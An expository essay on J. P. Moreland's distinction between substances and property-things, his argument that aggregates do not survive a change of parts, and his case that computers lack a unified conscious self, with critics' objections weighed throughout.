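# J. P. Moreland on substances and property-things: why he holds that a machine has no nature, soul or unified self

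## A van and a dog: the distinction between substances and property-things

J. P. Moreland is an American philosopher and theologian at Biola University, an evangelical university in California. He divides things with parts into two sorts. A substance, such as a dog, an acorn or a human being, has a nature of its own, and its parts depend on the whole for what they are. A nature, or essence, makes a thing the kind of thing it is and directs how it develops and acts. A property-thing, which Moreland also calls an ordered aggregate, consists of parts that existed before it and that someone arranged from outside, as with a table or a van.

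Moreland drew the distinction to settle questions about the unborn and the dying. His *Humanness, Personhood, and The Right to Die* (1995) is a reply to Robert Wennberg, a Christian ethicist who held that a permanently unconscious patient is still a living human but no longer a person. In *Is the Human Person a Substance or a Property-thing?*, Moreland and Mitchell (1995) applied the same distinction to embryos and fetuses. Moreland and Rae (2000) extended it to fetal research, cloning and euthanasia in *Body & Soul*. They mention artificial intelligence briefly in the first chapter, reporting that many people think advances in it make it likely that humans are just complicated computers. The moral purpose matters because many of the arguments move from a claim about who has rights to a claim about what exists.

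The idea has its root in the second book of Aristotle's *Physics*, which separates things that exist by nature from things that exist by craft. Animals and plants have a source of change and rest within themselves, and a bed does not. A bed will fall if dropped and rot if left in the rain, but it does so because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Aristotle borrows an example from the sophist Antiphon, who said that if a buried bed rotted and sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood and not another bed. Aristotle's *Categories* supplies the other half of Moreland's picture. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Substance* (2004) explains, in that work an individual such as Fido is a primary substance, "dog" names the kind of thing Fido is, and being fat or brown is something he can gain or lose while he goes on existing.

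### The Aerostar, the dog and the acorn

Moreland and Mitchell's example of a property-thing is a Ford Aerostar, a minivan of the 1980s and 1990s. They compare it with a dog and an acorn on several points.

Substances and property-things differ first in what orders their parts. Steel, glass and rubber have no tendency to become a van. Engineers imposed the pattern, but they could have imposed a different one, and each piece could have gone into something else. The van's parts therefore stand in external relations, such as distance, which can change while the things related stay what they are. A dog's organs stand in internal relations, which follow from the natures of the things related, and the dog's own essence orders them. Moreland's other 1995 paper adds that the outside principle ordering a property-thing may be a designer's mind or a law of nature, so the category includes more than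 artifacts. DiSilvestro (2003), in *A Review of the Book Body & Soul*, called the two categories organisms and mechanisms, which is useful shorthand but slightly too narrow.

According to Moreland, substances and property-things also differ in whether the parts depend on the whole or the whole depends on the parts. He points out that we define a chamber of the heart by reference to the heart, the heart by reference to the circulation, and the circulation by reference to the organism. A car door, by contrast, is still a car door when it is off the car. He accepts the odd consequence, which Aristotle drew, that a severed human hand is strictly speaking no longer human. Reichenbach (2002), in *Moreland & Rae, Body and Soul*, objects that a surgical team about to reattach a hand will ask for the human hand in the cooler, not the simian one. Definition alone also does not separate the two cases,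 because nobody could define a car door without mentioning cars. Moreland needs the stronger claim that a hand, unlike a car door, stops being what it was when it is detached.

The acorn example illustrates how a substance changes. An acorn grows into an oak and never into a dog, because its nature drives and limits its growth. It needs soil and water, but Moreland and Mitchell treat these as conditions that have no bearing on what the acorn is. Even an acorn that dries out on a pavement had the capacity to grow a trunk and leaves. The van has no such inner direction and changes when something acts on it.

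Dogs also belong to a natural kind, a class that would exist whether or not anyone had named it, and each member has the same nature. Human convention groups Aerostars together. Finally, a dog can lose a tooth or shed its fur and remain the same dog, whereas on their account a van that loses a part is, strictly speaking, replaced by a different thing. This last claim is the most contestable.

Much of this is description, and Moreland and Mitchell are open about how little of it they defend. For human beings they sketch four arguments and say that they lack the space to develop them:

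- Bodily organs, and the structures of consciousness, have their identity only within the whole to which they belong.
- A person stays absolutely the same through change, as each of us seems to know from our own case.
- Human beings pass through law-like stages of development, and there are changes no human could undergo and still exist.
- Libertarian free will, meaning choice that earlier causes do not fix, requires an agent who is a substance.

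The arguments from self-awareness and free will do not show that an acorn is a substance, and it is unclear how far they support that claim about a dog. The case for an oak has to rest on its organic parts and orderly development, and the objections from biology discussed later are directed at this part of the argument.

### Capacities, and why a nature does not come in degrees

Moreland explains what a nature is in terms of capacities, which he arranges in orders. Moreland and Mitchell give the example of a man called Smith, who has the first-order capacity to speak and write English. He can't speak French, but he could learn, so he has the second-order capacity to acquire that first-order capacity. At the top of the hierarchy are his ultimate capacities, which he has simply because he is human. Taken together as an ordered unity, these ultimate capacities are his nature. Smith could forget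 his English and still be Smith, but he would cease to exist if he lost his ultimate capacities.

A thing can realise its higher-order capacities only by developing lower-order ones. An acorn has the ultimate capacity to draw nourishment from the soil, but it must grow roots before it can use that capacity. On this scheme a defect is a missing lower-order capacity, so a colour-blind child still has the ultimate one. Moreland says the same of a patient in a persistent vegetative state, who may have permanently lost first-order capacities but is still, on his view, a person.

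It follows that having a nature is all or nothing. Being an even number, unlike weight, does not come in degrees, since four is no more even than two. Moreland and Mitchell say the same of natures, so an oak sapling is as much an oak as the full-grown tree, and it matures over the years as an oak, without becoming more of one.

Moreland and Mitchell are arguing against philosophers who define a person by what the person can do. Mary Anne Warren, for instance, lists consciousness, reasoning, self-motivated activity, communication and self-concepts. Someone under general anaesthetic displays none of these. A defender of the list will say that the patient still has the abilities but cannot exercise them for the moment, and Moreland and Mitchell answer that this already appeals to something beyond present function. They add that functions vary, so if personhood consisted in them, it would increase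 through infancy, level off and decline in old age, and rights would presumably rise and fall with it.

The anaesthetic case shows that we count capacities nobody is exercising. It is much less clear that the case shows we should count ultimate capacities too. A sleeping French speaker has already learned French, and an embryo has learned nothing, so someone could count only abilities whose basis is already in place. Also, if an ultimate capacity may be present even when nothing could ever realise it in this life, we cannot use behaviour to show that it is absent. We infer that it is present from the kind of thing we are looking at, so the whole argument depends on kinds and the natures behind them.

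A hierarchy of capacities does not distinguish living things from non-living things either. One of Moreland's own examples is a metal bar, which loses the capacity to reflect certain kinds of light when hot and regains it when it cools.

### Seven marks of a substance, and the soul

*Body & Soul* gathers the comparison into a list. Van Dyke (2009), in *Not Properly a Person*, reports seven attributes that Moreland and Rae require of any substance. Set against the 1995 description of the Aerostar, they come out like this:

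| Mark | What a substance must have | The van |
|---|---|---|
| Basic ownership of properties | It has its properties, and nothing more basic has it | Lacks it: no bearer underlies the parts and their properties |
| Unity at a time | The whole is prior to the parts, which get their identity from their role in it | Lacks it: the parts come first |
| Sameness through change | It stays the same thing while properties and parts come and go | Lacks it in the strict sense |
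| Lawlike change | It develops in regular ways that its nature lays down | Lacks it: outside forces change the van |
| Unity of the natural kind | Every member has the very same essence | Lacks it: people do the grouping |
| Final causality | It tends, of itself, to realise its nature fully | Lacks it: any purpose is its makers' |
| Individuation | It has a shared nature plus something that makes it this individual | Has no nature to individuate, though two vans are plainly two |

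So the van fails all seven tests, though it fails the last only in a technical sense. The tests are hardly separate, because four of them (lawlike change, the natural kind, final causality and individuation) involve a nature or essence, and anything without a nature fails all four.

Moreland holds that the soul carries a living thing's nature. He and Rae call their view of human beings Thomistic substance dualism, after Thomas Aquinas. On this view, the soul is immaterial and is the only substance in a human being, while the body is a living structure that depends on the soul for its existence. The human person is that soul, which forms and animates the body and can exist without it. Van Dyke argues that Aquinas rejected both claims. Reichenbach argues that if every living thing needs a soul to direct it, there must be plant souls, including the acorn's, a subject that Moreland and Rae do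 not discuss.

### Do organisms have natures?

The geneticist J. M. Thoday thought genetic variation counted against a common human nature, writing that "there are as many human natures as there are men." Moreland and Mitchell ask why, in that case, he calls them all human. If he replies that each person has an individual human nature and that "human" names the set of these natures, something must still make them all members of that set. Moreland and Mitchell consider an endless series of natures within natures, exact similarity as a brute fact, and one universal human nature that everyone shares, and they choose the last. They add that if we failed to find a single trait common to all humans, that would show only a limit to our knowledge, and that an essence may consist of a set of properties and the relations among them.

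This is the old argument for universals. If it showed that humans share an inner nature, it would show the same of Aerostars, which are also many things under one name, and Moreland does not think they share one. He can reply that Ford's design unifies Aerostars, whereas the human species is a naturally occurring class. But if a class can be unified without a shared inner nature, a common name is not enough to show that its members have one, and biologists have a rival account of what unites a species, which is common descent. Moreland and Mitchell also create a difficulty for themselves in the same paper when they argue against Lawrence Becker, who called the fetus a "human becoming". They ask what the genetic programme is "if not an essential nature". If the nature is the genetic programme, Thoday's evidence of variation bears directly on it.

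Evolution poses a more serious problem. In his paper on Wennberg, Moreland quoted the biologist Ernst Mayr, who held that unchanging essences with sharp gaps between them make evolutionary thinking impossible. He also quoted the philosopher David Hull, who concluded that if species evolve in anything like Darwin's way, they cannot have the natures that traditional philosophers ascribed to them. Moreland presented both as part of a line of thought he opposed. His general defence in 1995 was that the doctrine of substance answers metaphysical questions relatively independent of most empirical ones. He used it against the charge of vitalism, the discredited theory that a special force or fluid animates living things. Such a fluid would only be one more part in the machine, he said, whereas by an essence he meant the organism's own law of organisation and development. He also applied the defence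 to identical twins and to starfish that regrow from a fragment. We discover that some substances can give rise to others, he argued, and nothing in the notion of substance forbids this.

Thirty years later, Moreland took a different position on evolution. In a 2025 interview, Mind Matters' *Foundations of the Soul*, he recalled Hull's book and endorsed its main conditional claim, saying that if naturalistic evolution is true, organisms "just don't have natures". He added that the same holds if God guided the process. The members of a species would then resemble one another without having anything in common. Without a nature to appeal to, a biologist could say only that a dog is an organism on a certain branch of a cladogram, a diagram of branching descent.

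Moreland holds that if evolution is true, organisms have no natures, but he does not believe that it is true. He co-edited a large critique of theistic evolution, and Murray and Churchill (2020) replied in *Mere Theistic Evolution* that evolutionary theory is perfectly compatible with traditional Christian commitments. Moreland told his interviewer that without natures we lose the usual ground for equal human rights, since people differ in every ability that might replace a nature as that ground. This is a reason to hope that natures exist, but it is not evidence that dogs or acorns have them. Anyone who accepts both evolution and Moreland's conditional has to conclude that organisms have no natures.

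The contrast with the van would then largely disappear. The dog, like the Aerostar, would have no nature, so lacking one could no longer distinguish the van from living things. The dog would fail the same four marks. By Moreland's own definitions it would look like a property-thing, since he allowed in 1995 that a law of nature can supply the outside order. Dogs would still grow and heal, and nobody assembles them, but these are differences in how two physical things are organised. Only the arguments from self-awareness and free will would be unaffected, because they concern persons and don't depend on what a species is.

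Many Aristotelians think that Moreland concedes too much. Simpson, Koons and Teh, in *Neo-Aristotelian Perspectives on Contemporary Science*, count organisms as composite substances that belong to natural kinds with real natures. They leave it to empirical science to discover which kinds exist and what powers each has, and they mention artifacts as a possible exception. This view can be reconciled with evolution by specifying which sort of essence Darwin ruled out. Swanstrom, in *Zygon*, cites two definitions of essence. Mayr meant fixed ideas underlying all the variety in nature, while the philosopher Denis Walsh means the natures or capacities of individuals. Evolution changes populations over many generations, which rules out fixed types but is compatible with the fact that a particular acorn, if it grows at all, will grow into an oak.

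Such a view can also avoid a problem in *Body & Soul*. Moreland and Rae say there that if an organ evolved from one function to another, it still ought to perform the first, which Reichenbach called scientific nonsense. Shedding heat is a more important function of an elephant's ear flaps than collecting sound, and there is evidence that feathers evolved from scales that provided insulation. If purposes belong to the capacities of present organisms, the elephant's ears are doing what they should when they shed heat.

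The neo-Aristotelian answer restores the part of the contrast that Aristotle drew with his bed. The acorn has a source of growth within it, which the Aerostar lacks, whatever the acorn's remote ancestors were like. But the answer does not restore the claim that every member of a species has the same nature, with no more and no less, because individuals' capacities vary and one species gradually changes into its successor over many generations. Thoday's objection therefore still applies to that claim, which Moreland's case for equal rights needs.

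## A car with a replaced part, and a living body

Moreland and Mitchell claim that a van does not survive the loss of a part. Evolution has no bearing on this question. Their claim applies mereological essentialism, the thesis that a whole cannot gain or lose a part and remain the same whole. Mereology is the study of parts and wholes. They gave their reasons in a few sentences, and Moreland worked the argument out in full in *Why Mereological Essentialism Applies to Mereological Aggregates* (2023).

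The thesis is a premise in a familiar argument for the soul. A physical object with separable parts does not survive a change of parts, and my body and brain are such objects. But I do survive a change of parts, so I am not my body or my brain, and a soul is the only candidate left. In the 2023 paper Moreland defends only the premise about physical objects. He reports that even Charles Taliaferro, a dualist who thinks the argument is sound, would rather not rely on such a disputed premise.

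### Separable and inseparable parts

The definitions come from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who used "part" for anything particular that we can distinguish in an object. A separable part, such as a wheel, could exist without being part of its whole, while an inseparable part could not. An apple's redness is an inseparable part because it cannot exist apart from that apple. Another apple may be the same shade, but it has its own redness.

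Moreland distinguishes internal from external relations much as he did in 1995. If an internal relation did not hold, the things it relates would have to be different, but an external relation, such as distance, could stop holding while at least one of them stayed unchanged.

Moreland uses these terms to define two kinds of whole. A genuine whole has only inseparable parts, and only the natures of those parts unify it. It has holistic unity, and if its parts work together for an end, that end lies within the thing itself. An aggregate has at least two separable parts, which stand only in external relations to one another and to the whole. It has at most functional unity, meaning that its parts jointly cause some effect because of how they happen to be related. On his view, an engine's aim of turning the wheels exists only in our description of it.

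Moreland says that every whole is either a substance or a property-thing. The definitions alone don't guarantee this, because a whole with separable parts that stood in internal relations would be neither. He rules out such wholes by holding that separable parts, as such, have only external relations. This is uncontroversial for cars, but a kidney looks very much like a part that can be removed from the body and yet owes its character to its place there.

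### Replacing the battery

Suppose a car consists of a chassis *a*, an engine *b*, a gearbox *c* and a battery *d*, and a mechanic replaces *d* with a new battery, *e*. Moreland's own argument is about the smallest particles in the car, but the steps are the same. He asks what could make the repaired car the very car that came into the garage.

A car's parts cannot make it the same car after one of them is replaced. The car had *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and now it has *a*, *b*, *c* and *e*. Two lists that differ in even one item are different lists, and if we treat the items on each list as a single sum, the two sums are different too.

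Moreland argues that structure doesn't keep the car the same either. He separates a type of structure from an instance of it. The type is a general pattern that an identical car across the street also has, so it can't be what makes this car the particular car it is. The car's own instance of the pattern consists of particular relations, such as the connection between this engine and this battery. When *d* is removed, its connections go with it. The connection between *b* and *e* may be exactly similar to the old one, but it is a new connection. So the structure-instance is itself a kind of aggregate, and it has lost some of its members.

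The remaining candidate for what keeps the car the same is the car as a whole. Moreland grants that the car is not simply its parts, since a scrapyard could destroy the car and leave every part intact. But he argues that because the car exists only when its parts exist and stand in the right relations, the whole cannot preserve the car's identity when those parts change. He concludes that the car after the repair is a different car from the one before it. In a podcast interview, Mind Matters News' *Which Theory of Mind Best Explains Reality?* (2025), he made the same point by imagining five boards nailed together, with one replaced by frozen green jello. He said the number of parts doesn't matter, whether it is five or trillions.

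The step about structure may prove more than Moreland wants. If a car's structure-instance ends whenever the relations among its parts change, then turning the steering wheel ends it, because the distances between parts change. Moreland speaks of the "relevant" relations, which presumably excludes such changes, but he does not say how to pick the relevant ones. Someone could therefore pick the relation of being connected to some working battery or other, and the car would survive having its battery replaced.

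Most people think their car survives a new battery. Following the philosopher David Barnett, Moreland says this is because we mistakenly see an aggregate as a simple blob and so imagine that one thing lasts.

### Two objections

The objection Moreland rates most highly is that the car as a whole stays the same as a brute fact, with no further explanation. He replies that some things are better candidates for brute identity than others. He can see how something with no constituents might simply be itself, but he thinks the identity of a complex object needs an account. He then offers two principles about how an aggregate depends on its parts. The first is that having those parts belongs to its identity, and the second is that it exists only if they exist.

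Moreland's principle about existence does not establish his conclusion. Battery *d* is a separable part that still exists on the garage shelf after the mechanic removes it, so even if the car can't exist unless *d* does, that condition is still met. His principle about identity does yield the conclusion, but only by assuming it, since a car whose identity includes having exactly *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* can't exchange *d* for *e*. His opponents think that a car needs a battery but not this particular one, much as a committee needs members but can outlast every one of them. Philosophers call this generic dependence, as opposed to rigid dependence on particular items. Moreland says that anyone who rejects his principles should offer a better analysis of aggregates, which is a reasonable request but doesn't prove that dependence on parts is always rigid.

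The other objection comes from Kevin Corcoran, a Christian philosopher who believes that human persons are wholly physical. In a 2006 book he proposed that a living body stays the same body if its earlier stages cause its later ones by immanent causation, in which a thing's activity begins and ends within the thing itself. If this worked, it would distinguish dogs from cars without appealing to souls, because a dog's body makes its own new cells, while a car needs a mechanic to replace its parts.

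In one of his three replies, Moreland imagines a world where God directly causes everything that happens. He says people there would still last through change, and concludes that immanent causation is not necessary for lasting. Corcoran could deny that physical people would last in such a world. In another reply, Moreland says the proposal confuses what causes a thing to exist later with what makes the later thing identical to the earlier one.

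His best reply is that the proposal is circular. To count as immanent, a process must begin and end in the same substance, so we must already know that the substance is the same. This reply works against the medieval definition, which Moreland attributes to Corcoran, but it would not work against a definition of the right causal chain that left sameness out. Moreland says Dean Zimmerman has given the most rigorous account of immanent causation, but he sets it aside, partly because Zimmerman is concerned with uniform masses of stuff and with a weaker kind of persistence.

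### What the argument assumes

Moreland is addressing philosophers and scientists who start from the entities of physics and hold that everything larger can be fully broken down into smaller things and the relations among them. On this view, both cars and dogs are aggregates. He notes that philosophers who accept more kinds of entities may count some large objects as Aristotelian substances instead.

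So his conclusion is only that if large objects are aggregates, they do not survive a change of parts. The argument does not show that a dog's body is an aggregate, and an Aristotelian who denies that it is one can disregard the example of the car. Naturalists can also accept the conclusion. They can say that a car is a series of stages, each similar to the last and causally connected to it, and that "the same car" is a loose but useful way of talking about the series. Moreland and Mitchell said roughly this about the van.

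It is harder to say this about ourselves, which is why dualists like the argument. Even so, positing a soul is not the only solution. Corcoran (2003), in *Material Persons, Immaterial Souls and an Ethic of Life*, points out that Roderick Chisholm, who took mereological essentialism very seriously, once suggested that a person might be a tiny physical object in the brain that never gains or loses a part. Rickabaugh and Moreland, in *The Substance of Consciousness* (2023), discuss this option and stress that philosophers widely reject it. The view is odd, but it is consistent with mereological essentialism.

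### A kidney on ice

A human body replaces cells all the time, and a surgeon can move a kidney from one person to another. If the kidney still exists in the recipient, or on ice in transit, it can exist without being part of the donor. It was then a separable part by the 2023 definitions, and a genuine whole has no separable parts. So the donor's body was already an aggregate before the transplant, like the van.

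Moreland's statements about bodies are hard to reconcile. In his 1995 reply to Wennberg, he wrote that a dog's nose and claws stand in internal relations, and that a part removed from the dog loses its identity. In *The Origin of the Soul* (2010), he described the human body as a physical structure with "both separable and inseparable" parts. In 2023 he wrote that only substances without separable parts have holistic unity. Together, the 2010 description and the 2023 rule imply that the body is an aggregate. Yet in 2025 he told Mind Matters News that organisms are the classic example of a substance. When his host suggested that a person's cells could not be anybody else's, he replied, "That's exactly right."

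These statements can be reconciled if the organism is the soul. Van Dyke quotes a passage from *Body & Soul* that refers to "the organism or soul" as a whole that is prior to its body. On this reading, a dog is a substance because its soul is one, and its body by itself is no more a genuine whole than a van is. The distinction is then between souls and all bodies, rather than between organisms and artifacts, and living things count as substances only because each has a soul. Growth and healing might still be evidence of a soul's activity, but they would not make a body a substance.

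Moreland could reply that the kidney was never separable. He accepts Aristotle's view that a severed hand is not strictly a hand, and he could say the same of a kidney. The donor's kidney would then cease to exist when removed, and a new kidney, made from the same matter, would come into existence in the recipient. But his evidence for Aristotle's view is that a severed hand soon decays. A kidney on ice has not decayed, and once a surgeon connects it to a blood supply, it makes urine again. Moreland would also have to extend this reply to every cell that a laboratory keeps alive in a dish and every atom that we breathe out, because on his view a genuine whole can have no separable parts of any size.

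David Oderberg, writing in the volume that Simpson and colleagues edited, gives a more careful Aristotelian account. He says that something is an organ if it meets any one of three conditions:

- It is serving a whole organism.
- It is working as if it were, like a heart that doctors keep warm and pumping outside the body.
- It is in a state that preserves its power to serve, like a heart on ice before a transplant.

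An organ's identity comes from its function in an organism. It has no substantial form of its own (the inner principle that makes something one thing of its kind), and gets its unity from the organism it belongs to or came from. Oderberg says this even of a liver grown in a laboratory from someone's stem cells, because the cells came from a body with a substantial form.

This is much closer to what surgeons believe, and it identifies a difference between organs and car parts. An organ outside the body needs something that imitates bodily conditions, whereas a wheel can lean against a wall for years. But it doesn't solve the problem with Moreland's definition. Oderberg thinks a detached organ may still count as a part. Even if the heart on ice is still part of the donor, the donor is normally dead by the time the heart beats in someone else. The heart then exists without a donor for it to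 be part of, so it is separable in Moreland's sense.

Oderberg can accept this and still call the donor a substance, because he requires only that no part of a substance be a substance itself. In stating that old rule, Moreland wrote that no substance has "other substances (separable parts)" as constituents, as if substances and separable parts were the same. The transplanted heart suggests that they are not, because it can outlast its donor but has no life of its own. Its dependence is again generic, since it needs some suitable body but not the one it grew in.

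An Aristotelian can therefore keep the distinction between dogs and vans by giving up Moreland's requirement that a genuine whole have only inseparable parts. The difference would then depend on the dog's substantial form. Oderberg says no biologist could discover this form, and he infers it from the need to explain why an organism is one thing. Ferner (2014), however, argues in a thesis on the philosopher David Wiggins that transplants disturb the Aristotelian distinction between natural substances and biological artifacts.

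### Is the body part of the person?

If Moreland's distinction separates souls from bodies, he needs to explain how a person's body belongs to the person. Van Dyke argued in 2009 that if the human being is the soul, as Moreland and Rae hold, then either the body is no part of the human being or it is part of something immaterial. She assumes that they would reject the first option, because they want to give the body more importance than Descartes did. They would then have to accept that a physical body is part of something that isn't physical.

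She makes the same point about properties. Suppose David has blue eyes. If his soul is the only substance in him, and substances are what have properties, then his soul should have the blueness. It doesn't help to say that his body depends on his soul, because one thing can depend on another without giving the other its colour.

Moreland described the relation between soul and body more fully in 2010. He held that the soul is "in" the body as the essence that animates it, unifies its parts and makes it human. The body is "in" the soul as the outward expression of the soul's need for a body. The soul contains a law for forming a body, and this law takes up no space.

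If the body is "in" the soul only as a house is in an architect's plans, then the plan, but not the flesh, is part of the soul. Van Dyke thought Moreland would reject this option. The body might instead be an inseparable part of the soul. That fits Moreland's definition, since the body depends on the soul but not vice versa. But he also says that the body has separable parts, and if a part of a part is a part of the whole, the soul would have them too. Yet in the same paper he says that nobody can break a piece off a soul because souls have no separable parts.

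Moreland might answer that a kidney isn't strictly part of the body. He does call the body's physical and chemical parts "tools" that the soul's higher functions use. But if organs are tools, the person has very little body left, and his view comes close to the one he attributes to followers of Descartes, that a person is a soul attached to a machine.

*The Substance of Consciousness* aims to defend substance dualism in its broadest form and leave the nature of the body open, according to Biola University's excerpt from the book, *The Resurgence of Substance Dualism*. On this broad view, a living person consists "in one way or another" of a soul and a body, and could in principle exist without the body. The body can then be part of the person without being part of the soul, which avoids Van Dyke's dilemma. But a living person is then no longer simply a soul. Corcoran had already found, on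 a single page of *Body & Soul*, both the claim that a person is a unity of body and soul and the claim that a person is identical to a soul. He also asked how a thing could become identical with a part of itself, as would have to happen at death if a whole person became just the soul.

Rickabaugh and Moreland also consider two more definite accounts of embodiment. One is the "bodily soul" view, which *What does it mean to be a bodily soul?*, by Evans and Rickabaugh, presents as combining the best in Descartes and Aquinas. The other is a dualist version of "staunch hylomorphism", a firmly anti-materialist form of Aristotle's doctrine that living things are compounds of form and matter. Koons (2014), who defends staunch hylomorphism and distinguishes it from substance dualism, treats a thing's material parts as instruments that sustain it. That resembles Moreland's talk of tools, and it might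 explain how an organism can persist while gaining and losing organs. But if the person is a soul, as Moreland still says, this would not make the organs part of the person. "I am identical to a soul," he told Mind Matters News in 2025, adding that at death he would leave behind a corpse, not a body.

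## A computer and the unified self

If a person is a soul, then a computer, being an arrangement of matter, is not a person. Moreland has drawn this conclusion himself, mostly in interviews. His fullest remarks date from the early 2000s, when the Christian writer Lee Strobel, in *Do We Have Souls?*, asked him about machines that match or exceed human brain power. Moreland answered that computers have artificial intelligence, not intelligence, and that there is no "what it's like to be a computer". He was borrowing from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Moreland said that circuitry causes a computer's behaviour, whereas consciousness causes a conscious being's. He added that programmers might get a superintelligent computer to say it was conscious, but that it never could be, because consciousness is "an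 immaterial entity apart from the brain".

Moreland grants that a machine might behave as if it were conscious, so even a perfect imitation of a person would not be evidence against his view.

Moreland also compared a computerised bat with a real one. Suppose we knew everything about the computerised bat's circuits and could predict all its movements. If we knew as much about a real bat's brain and organs, we would still have no idea what it is like to be that bat. Moreland assumes that the computerised bat has no experience, but the comparison does not show this. If complete physical knowledge leaves out a real bat's experience, it would also leave out any experience the computerised bat had.

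In *What Is a Person and Why It Matters*, a 2023 Biola University interview, Moreland said that a rock, a pile of sand, "a very complicated computer", the brain and the body all obey the laws of chemistry and physics and so cannot choose freely. That can't be his reason for denying that computers are conscious, because he has no doubt that animals are conscious, yet he told Strobel that their souls are probably determined. Rickabaugh and Moreland give artificial intelligence about two pages of their long book, in a final chapter of research projects for dualists.

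### The argument in steps

None of the interview remarks depends on the distinction between substances and property-things. The following argument is a reconstruction, which applies the distinction to computers using premises that Moreland defends elsewhere:

1. A computer is an artifact.
2. Artifacts are property-things.
3. A property-thing is many separable things in external relations.
4. A conscious self is one undivided subject, which stays the same through change.
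5. So a computer is not a conscious self.

Steps 2 and 3 come from the distinction between substances and property-things. Step 1 is a fact about how engineers make computers, though neural networks complicate it. Step 4 is a claim about minds, and the comparison of a dog with a van does not support it.

Angus Menuge, who edited a companion to substance dualism with Moreland and Jonathan Loose, comes close to stating the whole argument. In *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI* (2025), he describes a machine as "an externally configured artifact consisting of an aggregate of parts". He applies this to transformers, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and similar systems. He finds no single subject in them, because they process many streams of information in parallel and their weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, are in constant flux. He is wrong about the weights, which change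 during training but normally stay fixed while people use the finished model. The activity passing through the network changes from word to word. Transformers do process information in parallel, as he says, but brains do too.

### Percentages and crowds

Moreland's main support for step 4 is direct awareness. In *Closing Arguments*, the last part of his 2025 Mind Matters interview, he said that when he attends to himself he is aware of a subject that has consciousness, lasts through time and is not a collection of anything. But even if we experience ourselves this way, it may not follow that we are souls. Vallicella, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Unity of Consciousness*, agrees that the self cannot be a mere bundle of states, but warns that a further step is needed to get from experiencing the self as unified to concluding that it is a simple, immaterial substance.

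Moreland adds that persons do not come in percentages. Someone who loses 55% of their brain has 45% of a brain, but is not 45% of a person. He cites people with Dandy-Walker syndrome who, he says, have a tenth of a brain or less and still marry and hold jobs. (His description fits severe hydrocephalus better, since Dandy-Walker is mainly a malformation of the cerebellum, but the argument doesn't depend on the diagnosis.) He says these people have lost some functioning but are no less persons. He concludes that a person is not a brain, because only a brain can come in percentages.

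But computers do not come in percentages in this sense either. If a technician removes half of a laptop's memory chips, we say that the laptop has lost some functioning, not that 50% of a laptop remains. We talk about companies and countries in the same way, without supposing that each has an indivisible core. Moreland therefore needs the stronger claim that a person, unlike a laptop, cannot be divided. The hard cases for that claim are patients whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, since some philosophers think that these patients have two streams of consciousness. Moreland mentioned such cases in the interview but did not discuss them.

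His other argument starts from the unity of consciousness, the fact that one subject has its sights, sounds and thoughts together. He used it against panpsychism, the view that matter's basic parts are conscious. If every part of you were conscious, he said, then at a football game you would be "literally a crowd". Each part would watch its own bit of the field, and nothing would see the whole game.

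This does not apply directly to computers, because someone can think that a computer might be conscious without thinking that its transistors are. But Moreland gave Strobel a version that does. When you look around a room, light from the table, the couch and the painting activates different regions of the brain, and no single region responds to all of them. If he were just his brain, Moreland concluded, he would be a crowd of parts, each aware of a different piece of the scene. The same would be true of a computer that handled each piece of an image on a different chip.

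A materialist would deny that each region has its own awareness and say that the brain as a whole sees the room. To rule this out, Moreland must show that a whole cannot see what no single part of it sees. Some activities belong only to wholes, as when an orchestra plays a symphony although no player plays all of it. But the orchestra doesn't hear the symphony, and Moreland could say that seeing is like hearing in this respect.

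Rickabaugh (2025) develops this kind of intuition in *Why There is No Us in Consciousness*, building on an argument by David Barnett. You and I are each conscious, but the pair of us could not be. Rickabaugh's explanation is that a subject of consciousness cannot have parts. A rival explanation is that two people are not connected to each other as the regions of a brain are. The intuition about pairs doesn't establish which explanation is right.

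Moreland's colleague Mihretu Guta also argues from the need for a subject. His *Some Reflections on Rickabaugh and Moreland's The Substance of Consciousness* (Guta, 2024) applies their book to strong AI, the idea that a computer could literally have a mind. On a Biola University podcast, he argued that there is no thinking without a thinker and challenged AI researchers to say which part of a computer thinks. This challenge assumes that some part must do the thinking, which is the point in dispute.

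Guta also claimed that humans are permanently superior to the machines they make, just as the first person to climb Everest will always have been the first. But a later climber may be better, and the fact that humans made a machine does not by itself limit what it can be.

### Powers that the parts lack

An obvious objection to the argument is that wholes can do things their parts can't. A computer can sort a list, for example, though none of its transistors can. Consciousness might be another power that appears only in the whole, even when the whole is an artifact.

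Rooney (2023), in *The Problem of Thomistic Parts*, discusses a criterion from Eleonore Stump, an interpreter of Aquinas, that would treat such powers as a mark of substances. Stump says that a substance has properties and causal powers that are not simply the sum of those its constituents have individually outside the whole, while an artifact is just the sum of its parts. Marmodoro and Page reply that many objects gain new properties or functions from their structure without being substances.

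Rooney defends Stump by explaining that the parts Stump compares with the substance are the things that could come to compose it. On Aquinas's view, those things do not survive as substances once they join it. Oxygen in haemoglobin has different bonds and a different structure from free oxygen, which Rooney takes to mean that it has stopped being a substance and become part of one. But bronze exists before a sculptor shapes it and does not depend on the shape, so a statue is only an arrangement of existing bronze.

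A computer seems to be like the statue, since a transistor is the same kind of thing on a circuit board as in its packet. But if a substance is something that changes the nature of its parts, a computer can have new powers without being a substance. The criterion then gives us no reason to rule out consciousness as one of those powers, unless we already know that only substances are conscious.

Moreland has a separate argument that consciousness could not arise in this way. He told Strobel that heating a bowl of water produces steam, which is still physical, and that rearranging matter produces only more complicated arrangements of matter. In his view, anyone who says that matter had the potential for consciousness all along has given up naturalism for panpsychism. The argument applies to neurons as much as to silicon, whether or not anyone designed the arrangement.

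### Unity as integration

Someone could agree that a self must be unified but say that its unity consists in how it integrates information. What I see and what I hear would belong to one subject because they can jointly affect what I say, remember and do. A computer could be unified in the same way, even though its chips could exist apart from it.

For Moreland this would be only functional unity, the kind an engine has. Menuge explains why that might not be enough. A computer component can exist outside the computer, but a thought must belong to someone. Two people may agree that the football season is too long, but each has their own thought, and who is thinking it is part of what makes it that thought. This is plausible, but it does not show that the thinker has no parts. A dent in a car's bonnet cannot exist without the bonnet, and no other surface can have that very dent, yet the bonnet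 has many separable parts.

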